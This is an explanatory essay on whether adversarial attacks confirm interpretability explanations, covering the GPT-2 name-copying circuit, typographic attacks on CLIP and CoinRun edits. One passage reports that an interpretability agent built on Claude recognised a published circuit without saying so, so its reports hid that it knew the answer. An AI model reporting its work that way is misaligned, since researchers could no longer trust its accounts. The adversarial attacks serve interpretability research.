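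Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, tested how well attributions predict which questions a later reading model will still answer the same way under this kind of attack. Always guessing the more common outcome was right 52.1% of the time. Predictions based on the model's confidence in its original answer were right 58.3% of the time, and those based on integrated gradients 61.6%. Their own method, which traces connections between pairs of words, was right 70.0% of the time.

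These figures are slightly inflated, because Ye and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave each method its best result on the same questions they tested it on. Even so, integrated gradients did only about three points better than the model's confidence, which anyone can get without an explanation.

### Question writers who could see the highlights

In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) let people design the attacks. They used Quizbowl, a quiz in which a host reads out clues, from hard to easy, and players interrupt when they know the answer. Experienced question writers tried to write questions that people could answer but a computer could not. As they typed, a screen showed the computer's five best guesses and the point at which it first had the right answer, and highlighted the words that influenced it most. The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions.

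The new questions were harder than ordinary questions for computers but not for people. One neural network's accuracy fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on questions from the first round, although the writers had aimed them at a different system. In a trial with 60 questions of each kind, human players answered 89.7% of the new questions correctly and 84.2% of the ordinary ones.

Sometimes the highlights plainly helped. In a question about conic sections, they marked the words "ellipse" and "parabola". The writer replaced the phrase containing them with a clue about a formula, and the computer answered "sphere". In another case, a writer repeatedly edited the highlighted words, but the neural model kept answering correctly. The writer eventually gave up and submitted a fairly ordinary question.

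The highlights may still have been right despite the failure. They estimate the effect of removing one word and leaving the rest in place. If three clues are each enough to reveal the answer, removing one may change nothing, as with the two parallel circuits in the imagined model.

It is hard to tell how much the highlights contributed overall, because the writers could also see the guesses change as they typed and could have worked by trial and error. Several writers told Wallace and colleagues that the most useful feature was being able to identify overused clues. But Wallace and colleagues compare the new questions with ordinary ones, whose writers were not trying to fool a computer. Measuring what the highlights add would require a comparison with writers who saw only the guesses.

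### Counting the tries

Someone who edits a question until the computer fails may have made dozens of attempts. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding by luck, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a base rate of 5%, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The table applies this calculation to the fingers example, in which the researcher starts out 30% confident in her hypothesis and each attempt has a 90% chance of success if the hypothesis is true. The table assumes that she tells her readers only that at least one attempt succeeded.

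| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if the hypothesis is false | Belief after hearing of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.52 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.40 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.32 |

If an attack was allowed 50 attempts, a reported success is almost no evidence for the explanation. Even ten attempts, the limit Casper and colleagues set for most of their copy/paste attacks, can make a success much weaker evidence.

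The researcher can avoid this problem by reporting every attempt. If the fingers hypothesis is true, about nine of ten attempts should succeed, so nine successes would be overwhelming evidence for it and only one success would be strong evidence against it. The calculation overstates the problem when the attempts are similar, because ten similar objects provide fewer than ten independent chances.

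### Attacks that a program generates

Generating attacks with a program that follows a fixed rule and counts all the results makes it easier to report a rate instead of a few chosen examples. In 2022, Casper, Kaivalya Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated the copy/paste attack. Their program first generates adversarial patches for an image classifier, as in the experiment with the bee. It then searches a collection of natural images for ones that produce similar activations inside the classifier, and pastes them into other pictures. They used it to find hundreds of weaknesses in the classifier.

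The program can make far more attempts than a person could, because nobody has to identify a patch as coloured circles before the attack begins. In the bee experiment, a person's description of the patch led to the traffic light, so the attack's success supported that description. In the automated version, a person looks for a description after the program has found images that work, so the description needs a separate test. To learn whether matching activations helps, researchers can paste in the same number of randomly chosen natural images and compare the success rates.

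In 2024, Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt automated attacks that start from neurons in CLIP. Many of these neurons respond to unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. The researchers' program describes each neuron with a short list of words, and they use the lists to find concepts that CLIP wrongly associates with a class. An image generator then draws pictures containing those concepts, and CLIP misclassifies some of them.

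These attacks come closer to testing a named component than the automated copy/paste attacks do. However, an image generator asked to combine unrelated concepts may draw something so odd that CLIP would get it wrong anyway. The attacks' success rate should therefore be compared with how often CLIP fails on equally odd pictures built from the words for other neurons.

### Retesting what a search finds

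Luck can also distort the results of an automatic search, because the search keeps the most extreme ones. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by retesting. They looked for failures in world models, which are networks that predict what will happen after a series of actions. In the main experiment, the network predicted what would happen as a simulated agent pushed a block towards a goal. Each search could try 64 of 12,016 possible starting situations.

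Random search found an error above a fixed level in 10.9% of runs, which implies that about one attempt in 550 succeeded. The researchers' method, which used earlier results to decide what to try next, succeeded in 54.7% of runs. It also used no explanation of the network, so an attack based on an explanation should have to beat this kind of search as well as random search.

The researchers then froze their list of failures and repeated the selected situations with new random seeds. The average of the larger errors was 1.31, compared with 1.19 for the standard starting situation, so the failures were repeatable but only modestly worse than normal. They also changed one detail of each situation by a single step. The same measure averaged 1.25 around the worst situations and 0.55 around random ones, which suggests that the failures covered whole regions of similar situations.

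Pasting the same traffic light into new photographs of bees would show whether the failure is repeatable. Testing whether the coloured circles cause it would still require different objects with coloured circles, such as billiard balls.

### Agents that already know the explanation

AI agents now carry out some interpretability research, and an agent may give the right explanation because it has already read that explanation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 language model. They asked it to work out what the parts of six published circuits do, using tools such as activation patching, and compared its answers with those of the human researchers.

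One of the circuits, in GPT-2, completes sentences with the right name. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed attention heads and described what they do. During the experiments, Claude did not mention that it recognised the task. It mostly avoided the original paper's terms and made mistakes, so a reader of its reports could easily have missed that it knew the published answer. For another circuit, it guessed an algorithm similar to the published one.

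Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its experimental results by mixing them with scrambled copies. The agent's accuracy on the GPT-2 circuit fell substantially only when the scrambled part made up more than 70% of the mixture. They conclude that memory alone can't explain its performance. The small effect of milder scrambling is harder to interpret, because the agent could have recovered the pattern from the noisy results or filled it in from memory.

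An attack that such an agent designs could succeed because the published explanation is good. That would be evidence for the explanation, but not for the agent's ability to find one. A control would be to give the agent fully scrambled results and ask it to design another attack. If that attack works equally well, the experiments inside the network contributed nothing to the first attack's success.

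## Does a successful attack single out one mechanism? The case of GPT-2 and duplicated names

Even a well-controlled attack can be consistent with several explanations. Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small does a simple task using the circuit of 26 attention heads described earlier. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". They built an attack from this explanation, and other researchers later re-examined both.

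A simple algorithm can do this. It finds all the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John), removes any name that appears more than once, and outputs the remaining name. Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit carries out these three steps.

### From the repeated name to the answer

Three groups of heads are mainly responsible for predicting "Mary". Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", where they attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat. S-inhibition heads act at the end of the sentence, where they read this record from the second "John" and make the name mover heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, so they mostly raise the score of "Mary".

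The remaining heads have smaller roles. Some provide a second way to detect the repetition, some lower the score of the name they attend to, and some are backups that copy names when the name mover heads are missing.

Wang and colleagues tested several of these roles separately. To check that name mover heads copy names, they calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

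Another experiment shows what the S-inhibition heads pass on. It again measures performance by the logit difference, the right name's score minus the wrong name's. If the right name is "Mary" and the difference is d, the model assigns "Mary" e^d times the probability of "John". On ordinary sentences, the difference averaged about 3.55, or odds of about 35 to 1.

The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from the name "John" wherever it appears, or away from the place where the repeated name first stood. To separate these two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When they reversed only the signal about the name, Mary's lead fell to 1.77. When they reversed only the signal about the place, the lead became −0.99, so the model preferred "John". A simple formula summarises the results of all their combinations quite well:

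Mary's lead ≈ 2.31 × (place signal) + 0.99 × (name signal)

Each signal counts as 1 in its original form and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when it refers to an unrelated name. The circuit relies more on where the repeated name first appeared than on which name it is. "Remove John" fairly summarizes the effect on ordinary sentences, but it doesn't explain how the heads produce that effect.

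### A faithful circuit with something missing

When the circuit ran alone, Mary's average logit lead was 0.46 smaller than in the whole model. The circuit therefore kept 87% of the lead, which is a good score for faithfulness. But a simpler circuit, with half as many heads and no backup heads, came within 0.1 of the whole model's lead, so faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

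The larger circuit did better on most tests of completeness but failed a greedy search. The search removed heads one at a time, favouring those that most widened the gap between circuit and model, and found sets whose removal left the two up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original lead. The worst sets mixed heads from different groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what their circuit was missing. So they knew the explanation was incomplete when they built an attack from it.

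### The attack and its control

If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating Mary's name should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues added a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the introduction of the two people and before the part where John gives something away, so that both names appeared twice. As a control, they added the same kind of sentence about John.

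| Sentences | Average lead of "Mary" | Average probability of "Mary" | How often "John" scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| With an extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| With an extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

This control is better than those in most of the earlier attacks. The control sentences are as long as the attack sentences, come from the same templates and interrupt the story at the same point. Only the name differs, and changing it raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.4% to 23.4%. Wang and colleagues also predicted the direction of the error, but they compared only two names, so "John" was the only possible wrong answer.

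"Interpretability in the Wild" acknowledges that the attack is simple enough that someone could have found it without the circuit, given enough effort. It also says that its authors did not fully understand why the attack worked. In the attack sentences, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as to the second "John". Ordinary sentences contain no second "Mary", so the analysis behind the circuit had not covered this behaviour.

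### More often right than the algorithm allows

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) asked in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* why GPT-2 did so well under attack. An algorithm that removes every repeated name has no name left to output when both are repeated, yet GPT-2 chose the right name more than three-quarters of the time even in the original attack.

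The test used 200 prompts of each kind. Adding one sentence, such as "Mary was happy", cut Mary's average lead from 3.484 to 2.118. Adding a second, such as "Mary sat on a bench", cut it to 1.227. The model therefore still favoured "Mary" by odds of more than 3 to 1 when her name appeared three times and John's twice.

Nainani and colleagues say that GPT-2 preferred the right name about 89% of the time when Mary's name appeared twice. They seem to have calculated this figure from the average lead, because a lead of 2.118 gives "Mary" 89% of the two names' combined probability. If so, the figure isn't a count of right answers and should not be compared directly with the 23.4% of wrong answers in the earlier study. The average leads are easier to compare. One extra sentence about Mary lowered her average lead by 2.32 in the earlier study and by 1.37 in this one, so the attack was weaker on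 the new prompts, which came from different templates.

### What the rival explanations predict

The table compares the results with three explanations. The first is the strict algorithm, which removes every repeated name. The second is a simple rule to prefer the name mentioned least. The third is that extra sentences disrupt the model regardless of their content. The last three columns show what each explanation predicts, either the name the model will favour or a change.

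| Prompt | Mentions of John, Mary | Mary's lead, 2022 study | Mary's lead, 2024 study | Remove every repeated name | Prefer the name mentioned least | Extra sentences confuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2, 1 | 3.55 | 3.48 | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| One more sentence about John | 3, 1 | 3.64 | not tested | Mary | Mary | smaller lead |
| One more sentence about Mary | 2, 2 | 1.23 | 2.12 | neither | neither | smaller lead |
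| Two more sentences about Mary | 2, 3 | not tested | 1.23 | neither | John | smallest lead |

All three explanations predict that the attack will do some damage, so the bare fact that it succeeded cannot decide between them.

The strict algorithm is consistent with the first two rows. In the third it removes both names, so the lead should be about 0 and the model should choose "John" about half the time. Some other part of the model could break the tie in Mary's favour, but that tie-breaker should give the same lead in the fourth row, because the algorithm cannot remove Mary twice. The lead instead fell by another 0.89, which the strict algorithm cannot explain even with a tie-breaker.

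The rule about the name mentioned least does worse. In the fourth row, Mary's name appears three times and John's twice, so the rule favours "John". (Nainani and colleagues also conclude that the answer should be John, but mistakenly say this is because his name appears most often.) GPT-2 favoured "Mary", so the rule picks the wrong name, and a small adjustment cannot fix that.

The third explanation fits the last two rows but fails the control. An extra sentence about John slightly increased Mary's lead.

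However, the control does not rule out a mixture. A sentence about John might confuse the model a little and also help it by repeating John's name, and the two effects might cancel out. Suppose that

Mary's lead = a + b × (mentions of John − mentions of Mary) − c × (extra sentences)

The three results from the 2022 study then give a = 2.35, b = 1.21 and c = 1.12. On this account, an extra sentence about Mary lowers her lead by 1.21 because it repeats her name and by 1.12 merely because it is there, so almost half the drop is unrelated to repetition. The perfect fit is no evidence for the formula, because three unknowns were fitted to three results. The 2024 results can test one prediction of the formula, that a second sentence about Mary lowers her lead as much as the first. That would have reduced her lead to 0.75, but the measured value was 1.23.

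It is equally possible that an extra sentence doesn't reduce Mary's lead and that a third "John" adds nothing because his name was already a repeat. Testing an extra sentence that names nobody, such as "It was a sunny day", would distinguish the two explanations. If Mary's lead fell by about 1, much of the original attack's success would be due to the interruption.

### The right direction and the wrong size

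The 23.4% error rate fits the prediction that repeating Mary's name would cause more errors, though it is well below the roughly 50% that the strict algorithm predicts if taken literally. The result therefore supports the claim that repeating a name makes the model less likely to choose it, but is evidence against the claim that the model chooses by the strict algorithm.

It would not take many sentences to show this. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove a lower limit on the number of trials needed to establish a claim about a network:

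average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D

Here α is the accepted risk of a false conclusion, and D is the average evidence per trial against the closest alternative that would make the claim false. The evidence from one trial is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If the model's true error rate is 23.4% and the closest alternative is 50%, then

D = 0.234 × ln(0.234 / 0.5) + 0.766 × ln(0.766 / 0.5) ≈ 0.15

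With α = 0.05, the limit is about 20 attack sentences if the sentences are independent. If two explanations predict the same error rate on every sentence, D is 0 and no number of sentences is enough. This was true of neurons A and B in the fish classifier.

Predicting the size of the effect therefore makes the test more severe, as predicting the specific wrong label does for an image classifier. But only a quite detailed explanation implies a size. The three-step algorithm implies one only if we also assume that nothing else in the model favours either name, and the difference between the two studies suggests that the size also depends on the prompt's wording.

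### The circuit alone does not fall for the attack

Nainani and colleagues also ran the original circuit by itself on the new prompts. If the circuit carries out the algorithm, as claimed, these prompts should have hurt its performance at least as much as the whole model's, but they hardly affected it.

| Prompt | Whole model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
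| Ordinary | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| Mary's name twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Mary's name three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The numbers are Mary's average lead. With her name tripled, the circuit's lead was about 2.6 times the model's.

This happens because averages replace every signal outside the circuit's own connections. In ordinary sentences, "John" is the only repeated name, so the connections that detect repetition start from the second "John". The circuit includes no connections from a second "Mary" because those sentences don't contain one.

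On an attack sentence, the whole model detects both repetitions. One S-inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", so it does little to favour either name. But when the circuit runs alone, the averages remove the signal that "Mary" is a repeat. The duplicate token heads can detect only the repeated "John", and the S-inhibition head gives John's second mention more than twice as much attention as Mary's. The name mover heads then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary", which happens to be the right answer.

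Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, where S2 is their label for the second mention of John. The circuit gets the answer right because the testing method blocks information about half of the problem. When they restored ten connections from the second "Mary", the circuit's lead fell to 1.621, or 77% of the whole model's. Restoring twenty connections for the prompts with three mentions lowered the lead to 79% of the model's. The new circuits used the same 26 heads as the old one.

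This artefact did not cause the original attack's success, because Wang and colleagues attacked the whole model, but it changes what the success supports. They based their prediction on the description "the model detects repeated names". If they had instead run their circuit on the attack sentences, they would have expected the attack to fail. The successful attack is therefore evidence for the description and against the exact list of connections.

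The whole model's behaviour also suggests why the attack only partly worked. Two other S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" even when Mary's name is also repeated. If some heads keep steering the model away from John while another does so less consistently, Mary's lead should shrink without disappearing. This explanation is better than the strict algorithm, but Nainani and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on a new prediction.

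### Mistakes on ordinary sentences

GPT-2 sometimes chooses the wrong name without any attack. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), it did so for 884 of 100,000 ordinary sentences. The original circuit agreed with the model on more than 99% of the sentences the model got right, but on only about 15% of those the model got wrong. On the other 85% or so, the circuit gave the right answer.

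Researchers had missed this because errors are so rare that they barely affect an average. It matters a great deal for a test by attack, because an attacker wants to know when the model will fail, and a circuit that corrects most of the model's mistakes is a poor guide to them.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for the circuit's missing parts and added 63, each a head at a particular position in the sentence. They tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong. The larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of these errors, compared with 14.2% for the original, while its agreement with the model on the other sentences fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Comparable random additions reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors.

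Many of the recovered errors depended on the object that John gives away, which the three-step algorithm ignores. Zhang and colleagues studied the 137 errors that only the larger circuit reproduced. They replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with what those heads would have taken from the word "snack", and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. This restored the right name in 107 cases. In 68 of these, the correction disappeared when they held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, so the object affected the answer through heads that were already in the circuit.

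A second cause was the processing of Mary's name. Five heads in the first layer change how easily later heads find the name, and this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Zhang and colleagues did not test the attack sentences, so it is unknown whether the added heads matter for those sentences.

### "The keys"

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) found a far more damaging input without looking for an attack. The study tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences of the same kind, with eight possible objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which John gave away "the keys", and on 19 of the 255 sentences with other objects.

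They used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that were more active when the model failed. A labelling program had described the strongest feature as related to cryptographic keys, and it was almost inactive except when the sentence contained "the keys". One possible explanation is that the word "keys" activates a concept from computer security, which interferes with the choice of name.

Suppose a researcher had thought of this explanation first and tested it with an attack. She would have predicted that "the keys" breaks the model and been right 93% of the time. With a base rate of 7.5%, the likelihood ratio is about 12, which looks like strong support.

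But the explanation did badly when Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested it inside the network. Removing the feature should have restored the right answers, but the number of sentences the model got right fell from three to two out of 45. When they repeated the study with five random samples of sentences, "the keys" caused failures in 75% to 93% of cases in each sample, but this feature came out strongest in only one. So "the keys" does cause failures, though probably not for the reason the cryptography explanation gives. However, they removed only one feature in one layer, so a group of features or an earlier layer could still be responsible.

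A second attack using "the password" instead of "the keys" could have exposed the problem without examining the model's internals. "The password" should also cause the failure if the cryptographic meaning is responsible, but not if the cause is something about the phrase "the keys".

It is also unclear whether GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one in these failures. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the sentence freely and counted any first word other than the right name as wrong, whereas Wang and colleagues compared only the two names. GPT-2 might continue "gave the keys to" with "the", as in "the manager", and still give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". This difference in scoring probably also explains much of the gap between GPT-2's 79.7% accuracy in Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study and the more than 99% in the others.

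### One circuit or several

GPT-2 may use different methods for different sentences, though the rival explanations so far have all assumed that it does the task in one way. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence by finding which signals cause each head to attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into groups that depended heavily on whether John or Mary came first. The same heads often appeared in both groups but received different signals, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name.

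The order of the names affects the attack too. Nainani and colleagues found that the attack worked less well on GPT-2 when Mary's name came first, and they traced this to a head that attends mostly to whichever name appears first. None of the three explanations in the table involves order. An average over both orders, such as the 23.4%, may therefore combine two error rates with different causes.

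The circuit can also vary between models that perform about equally well. He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in the random numbers used in training. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. The researchers used activation swaps to look for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer in each model. GPT-2 small needed three heads and the others needed two each. With a threshold of 95% for successful swaps, the number of heads varied even among the five. In one of them, it went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while the model remained accurate.

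These sets are much smaller than the 26-head circuit because the rest of the model keeps working during the swap. The result shows that accuracy on ordinary sentences does not determine which heads carry the answer. Attack sentences might still distinguish the models, but He and colleagues did not try any. If all six models failed at about the same rate when Mary's name appeared twice, the attack would not distinguish a two-head set from a three-head set.

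But different heads may carry out the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied how five Pythia language models copy a word that followed the same sequence earlier in the text, and varied how common the words were. An automatic method extracted 75 circuits from the models. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and those for rare words were larger, as if the models treated the two kinds of word differently.

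The researchers then found that connections identified with one kind of word mostly helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits was enough to reach at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of word produced different circuits that did the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds one of many interchangeable circuits, and that which one it finds reveals little about the mechanism. Their tests could detect a real difference, since they found one in small networks that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules.

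This makes it harder to say how many mechanisms GPT-2 uses for the names. The two or three heads in the study by He and colleagues could be carrying out the same steps. The groups that Franco and colleagues found are better evidence for separate mechanisms, since the signals differed even where the heads were the same. But Bayat Makou and colleagues did not examine signals inside a head, and they point out that nobody has tested whether those groups are interchangeable. One could test this by taking the signals traced from sentences that name Mary first and checking whether they still produce the right answer, and the same errors under attack, in sentences that name John first.

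## Does the attack work through the part of the network that the explanation names?

Wang and colleagues attacked GPT-2 by repeating Mary's name, and in other experiments they removed attention heads to see what each one did. A researcher can combine the two tests by blocking a component during the attack. If the attack works through the component her explanation names, blocking that component should make the attack fail, and the network should still do as well as before on ordinary inputs.

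### Blocking a component during the attack

Suppose the researcher thinks that neuron A in the fish classifier responds to fingers and raises the fish score. She pastes fingers onto photographs of shoes and counts how many the classifier still gets right. She then checks whether the fingers make neuron A more active, and whether carrots in the same place activate it much less. If the neuron does not respond to the fingers, that is evidence against the explanation. If it does, she blocks it by holding its activation at its average for ordinary photographs, and tests the classifier again on shoes with and without fingers.

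The quantity to measure is the share of the attack's effect that disappears:

share removed = 1 − (A′ − a′) / (A − a)

A is the intact network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, and a is its accuracy on attacked ones. A′ and a′ are the same two accuracies with the neuron blocked. The share is 100% if the attack no longer does any damage and 0% if it does as much as before. Some invented results show how to read it:

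| Blocked neuron | Accuracy on ordinary shoes | Accuracy on shoes with fingers | Attack's effect | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 60 points | – |
| A | 88% | 76% | 12 points | 80% |
| B | 89% | 33% | 56 points | 7% |
| C | 45% | 25% | 20 points | 67% |

With neuron C blocked, the classifier gets most shoes wrong even without an attack, and its accuracy under attack falls too. The gap between the two accuracies shrinks by two-thirds only because accuracy without the attack falls further. The share of the attack's effect that blocking removes therefore means little unless ordinary accuracy stays about the same.

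This test lets the researcher distinguish neuron A from neuron B, which she could not do by pasting fingers. After one successful attack at a base rate of 5%, her belief that neuron A carries the finger habit was about 0.44. Suppose that blocking neuron A has a 90% chance of removing most of the effect if it carries the habit, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The result in the table then raises her belief to about 0.93.

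### What remains open after a successful block

Neuron A may be necessary for the attack without being a finger detector. It could respond to pink stripes, or it could be a relay through which almost any pasted object affects the label. To check whether it is a relay, the researcher needs a second attack that works by another route, such as pasting wheels onto a shoe to get the label "car". If blocking neuron A stops the finger attack but not the wheel attack, the neuron is at least fairly specific.

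She should also block other neurons chosen at random from the same layer. Holding any neuron at its average gives later layers slightly unfamiliar inputs, which might prevent a particular wrong answer by accident.

If the attack still works after a component is blocked, that result can also be misleading, because other components may take over from the blocked one. This happened when Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that copy names in GPT-2. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) allows for this in one of its circuit comparisons by removing backup components along with the main ones.

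The shares of the attack's effect removed by blocking different components need not add up to 100%. Blocking one of two neurons removes the whole effect if the attack needs both, and none of it if either alone is enough. So if blocking neuron A removes 80% of the effect, that doesn't mean neuron A contributes 80% of it.

### The heads that read text in CLIP

The typographic attack on CLIP, in which a word written in the picture changes the label, has come closest to a full test of this kind. CLIP cuts a picture into patches, and attention heads carry information from the patches to a summary token, which CLIP compares with the candidate labels. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) searched five open versions of CLIP for heads that carry information about written words to this token.

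They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the picture went to the text. In the smallest model, a few heads in the later layers scored far above the rest. The highest-scoring head also paid more attention to pictures that contained added text, and this alone identified the picture with added text in 88.7% of comparisons with an ordinary one. Many of the apparent mistakes turned out to be ordinary pictures that already contained text, in watermarks or copyright tags.

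Hufe and colleagues then removed heads one at a time, starting with the highest scores, by setting their contributions to the summary token to zero. They kept a removal only if it improved accuracy on pictures with wrong labels written on them, and they stopped if accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by a percentage point or more. The table applies the formula above to the accuracies they report for 100 classes of ImageNet pictures. The last column shows a comparison in which a program found and blurred the writing, with the network left intact.

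| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy with a wrong label written on the picture | Share removed by blocking heads | Share removed by blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 70% | 79% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 74% | 84% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 73% | 87% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 62% | 90% |
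| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 74% | 82% |

A small set of heads therefore carries most of the attack's effect, and CLIP recognises objects almost as well without them. Blurring the writing gives only a rough estimate of how much effect there was to remove, since even illegible writing covers part of the object. In ViT-G, the heads account for only about two-thirds of the effect that blurring removes, so much of the writing's influence in that model must pass through other parts of the network.

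The blurred pictures also serve as a control, although the paper does not discuss them as one. If removing the heads made CLIP better at recognising cluttered pictures in general, it should also help when the text is too blurred to read. On the blurred pictures, removing the heads left accuracy almost unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.1 points.

Hufe and colleagues kept only the removals that helped, so some of the improvement could come from selection. They did not include a control with random heads. They could put randomly ordered heads through the same procedure and see how much of the effect disappears. Selection is unlikely to explain most of the result, though. The heads were chosen using pictures with text added by a program, but removing them also raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points on 1,000 attacks written on Post-it notes.

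A medical example shows why the measure has to include ordinary accuracy after the block. Hufe and colleagues repeated the procedure on a version of CLIP for classifying skin lesions. On one collection of pictures, misleading text cut accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. With the heads removed, it cut accuracy only from 84.4% to 81.4%, so the removal eliminated 86% of the attack's effect. On another collection, HAM10k, removing the heads eliminated only about 2% of the effect. Accuracy under attack rose from 19.5% to 24.4%, but accuracy on the ordinary pictures rose by almost as much, from 35.7% to 40.2%.

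If the heads read text, removing them should make CLIP worse at tasks that require reading. When CLIP had to pick the word shown in a picture from a short list of candidates, removing the heads lowered its accuracy by 12 to 31 percentage points. But ViT-bigG still recognised 54.5% of the words, down from 74.8%, so other heads must also carry written words to the summary.

Hufe and colleagues also adjusted how strongly these heads attended to the picture without removing them. The attack weakened when they reduced the attention and strengthened when they increased it. This two-way effect is better evidence than removal alone. Forcing a component into an unusual state can give misleading results, as the patch that opened an unused path in GPT-2 did, but here the heads' behaviour already varied in the same way without intervention.

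The experiment did not block the neurons named in OpenAI's original explanation, so they could still contribute to the attack after the heads pass on information about the text. But removing the text-reading heads barely affected object recognition, which fits the rival idea that CLIP uses separate components to read text and recognise objects.

Hufe and colleagues also did not test attacks designed to get around the missing heads. They say this was not feasible because an attacker cannot optimise written text by small, continuous adjustments. But a program could try many fonts, sizes and positions, and keep those that work through the remaining heads.

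### Blinding a game-playing agent to one obstacle

A researcher can also change the network itself, instead of attacking its input, and predict what it will then get wrong. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding RL Vision* with a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past moving enemies and stationary buzzsaws to reach a coin. The game generates new levels at random, so the network cannot succeed by memorising them.

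The network estimates its chance of finishing the level as it plays. Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients to find what in a hidden layer raised or lowered this estimate, and grouped the contributions into a few directions in the layer's activations. One direction seemed to correspond to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left. They then edited the network's weights so that the next layer could no longer receive a chosen direction v:

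new activations = a − v × (a · v) / (v · v)

Here a is the list of activations at one place in the picture, and a · v measures how far they point along v. The formula subtracts that part. Each direction lay almost entirely along one of the layer's 32 channels, so the edit was almost the same as deleting that channel.

If the explanation is right, an agent without the buzzsaw direction should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play normally. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, broken down by what it hit.

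| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy direction | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other failures. This is a severe test, because random damage to a network would rarely increase failures at only one kind of obstacle. Hilton and colleagues do not report edits along random directions, but each edit serves as a control for the other. Removing the enemy direction left failures at buzzsaws unchanged but slightly increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round after the agent has failed to detect them.

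Making the buzzsaws invisible, which simulates complete blindness to them, raised failures at them by 31.8 percentage points (last row). The edit raised failures by 12.4 points, or 39% as much. Repeating the editing procedure got the agent to about 50% blindness at most before its other abilities suffered. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The direction they found is specific and makes a real difference, but it doesn't fully explain how the network detects buzzsaws.

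One of their observations could be turned into an attack. At one point, while the character was crouching against a mottled background, the network's estimate of success fell from 94% to 85%. Their analysis indicated that the network had mistaken the character for a buzzsaw. A researcher could build levels with similar backgrounds, confirm that the estimate drops, and then run the edited network on them. If the mistake works through the buzzsaw direction, most of the drop should disappear.

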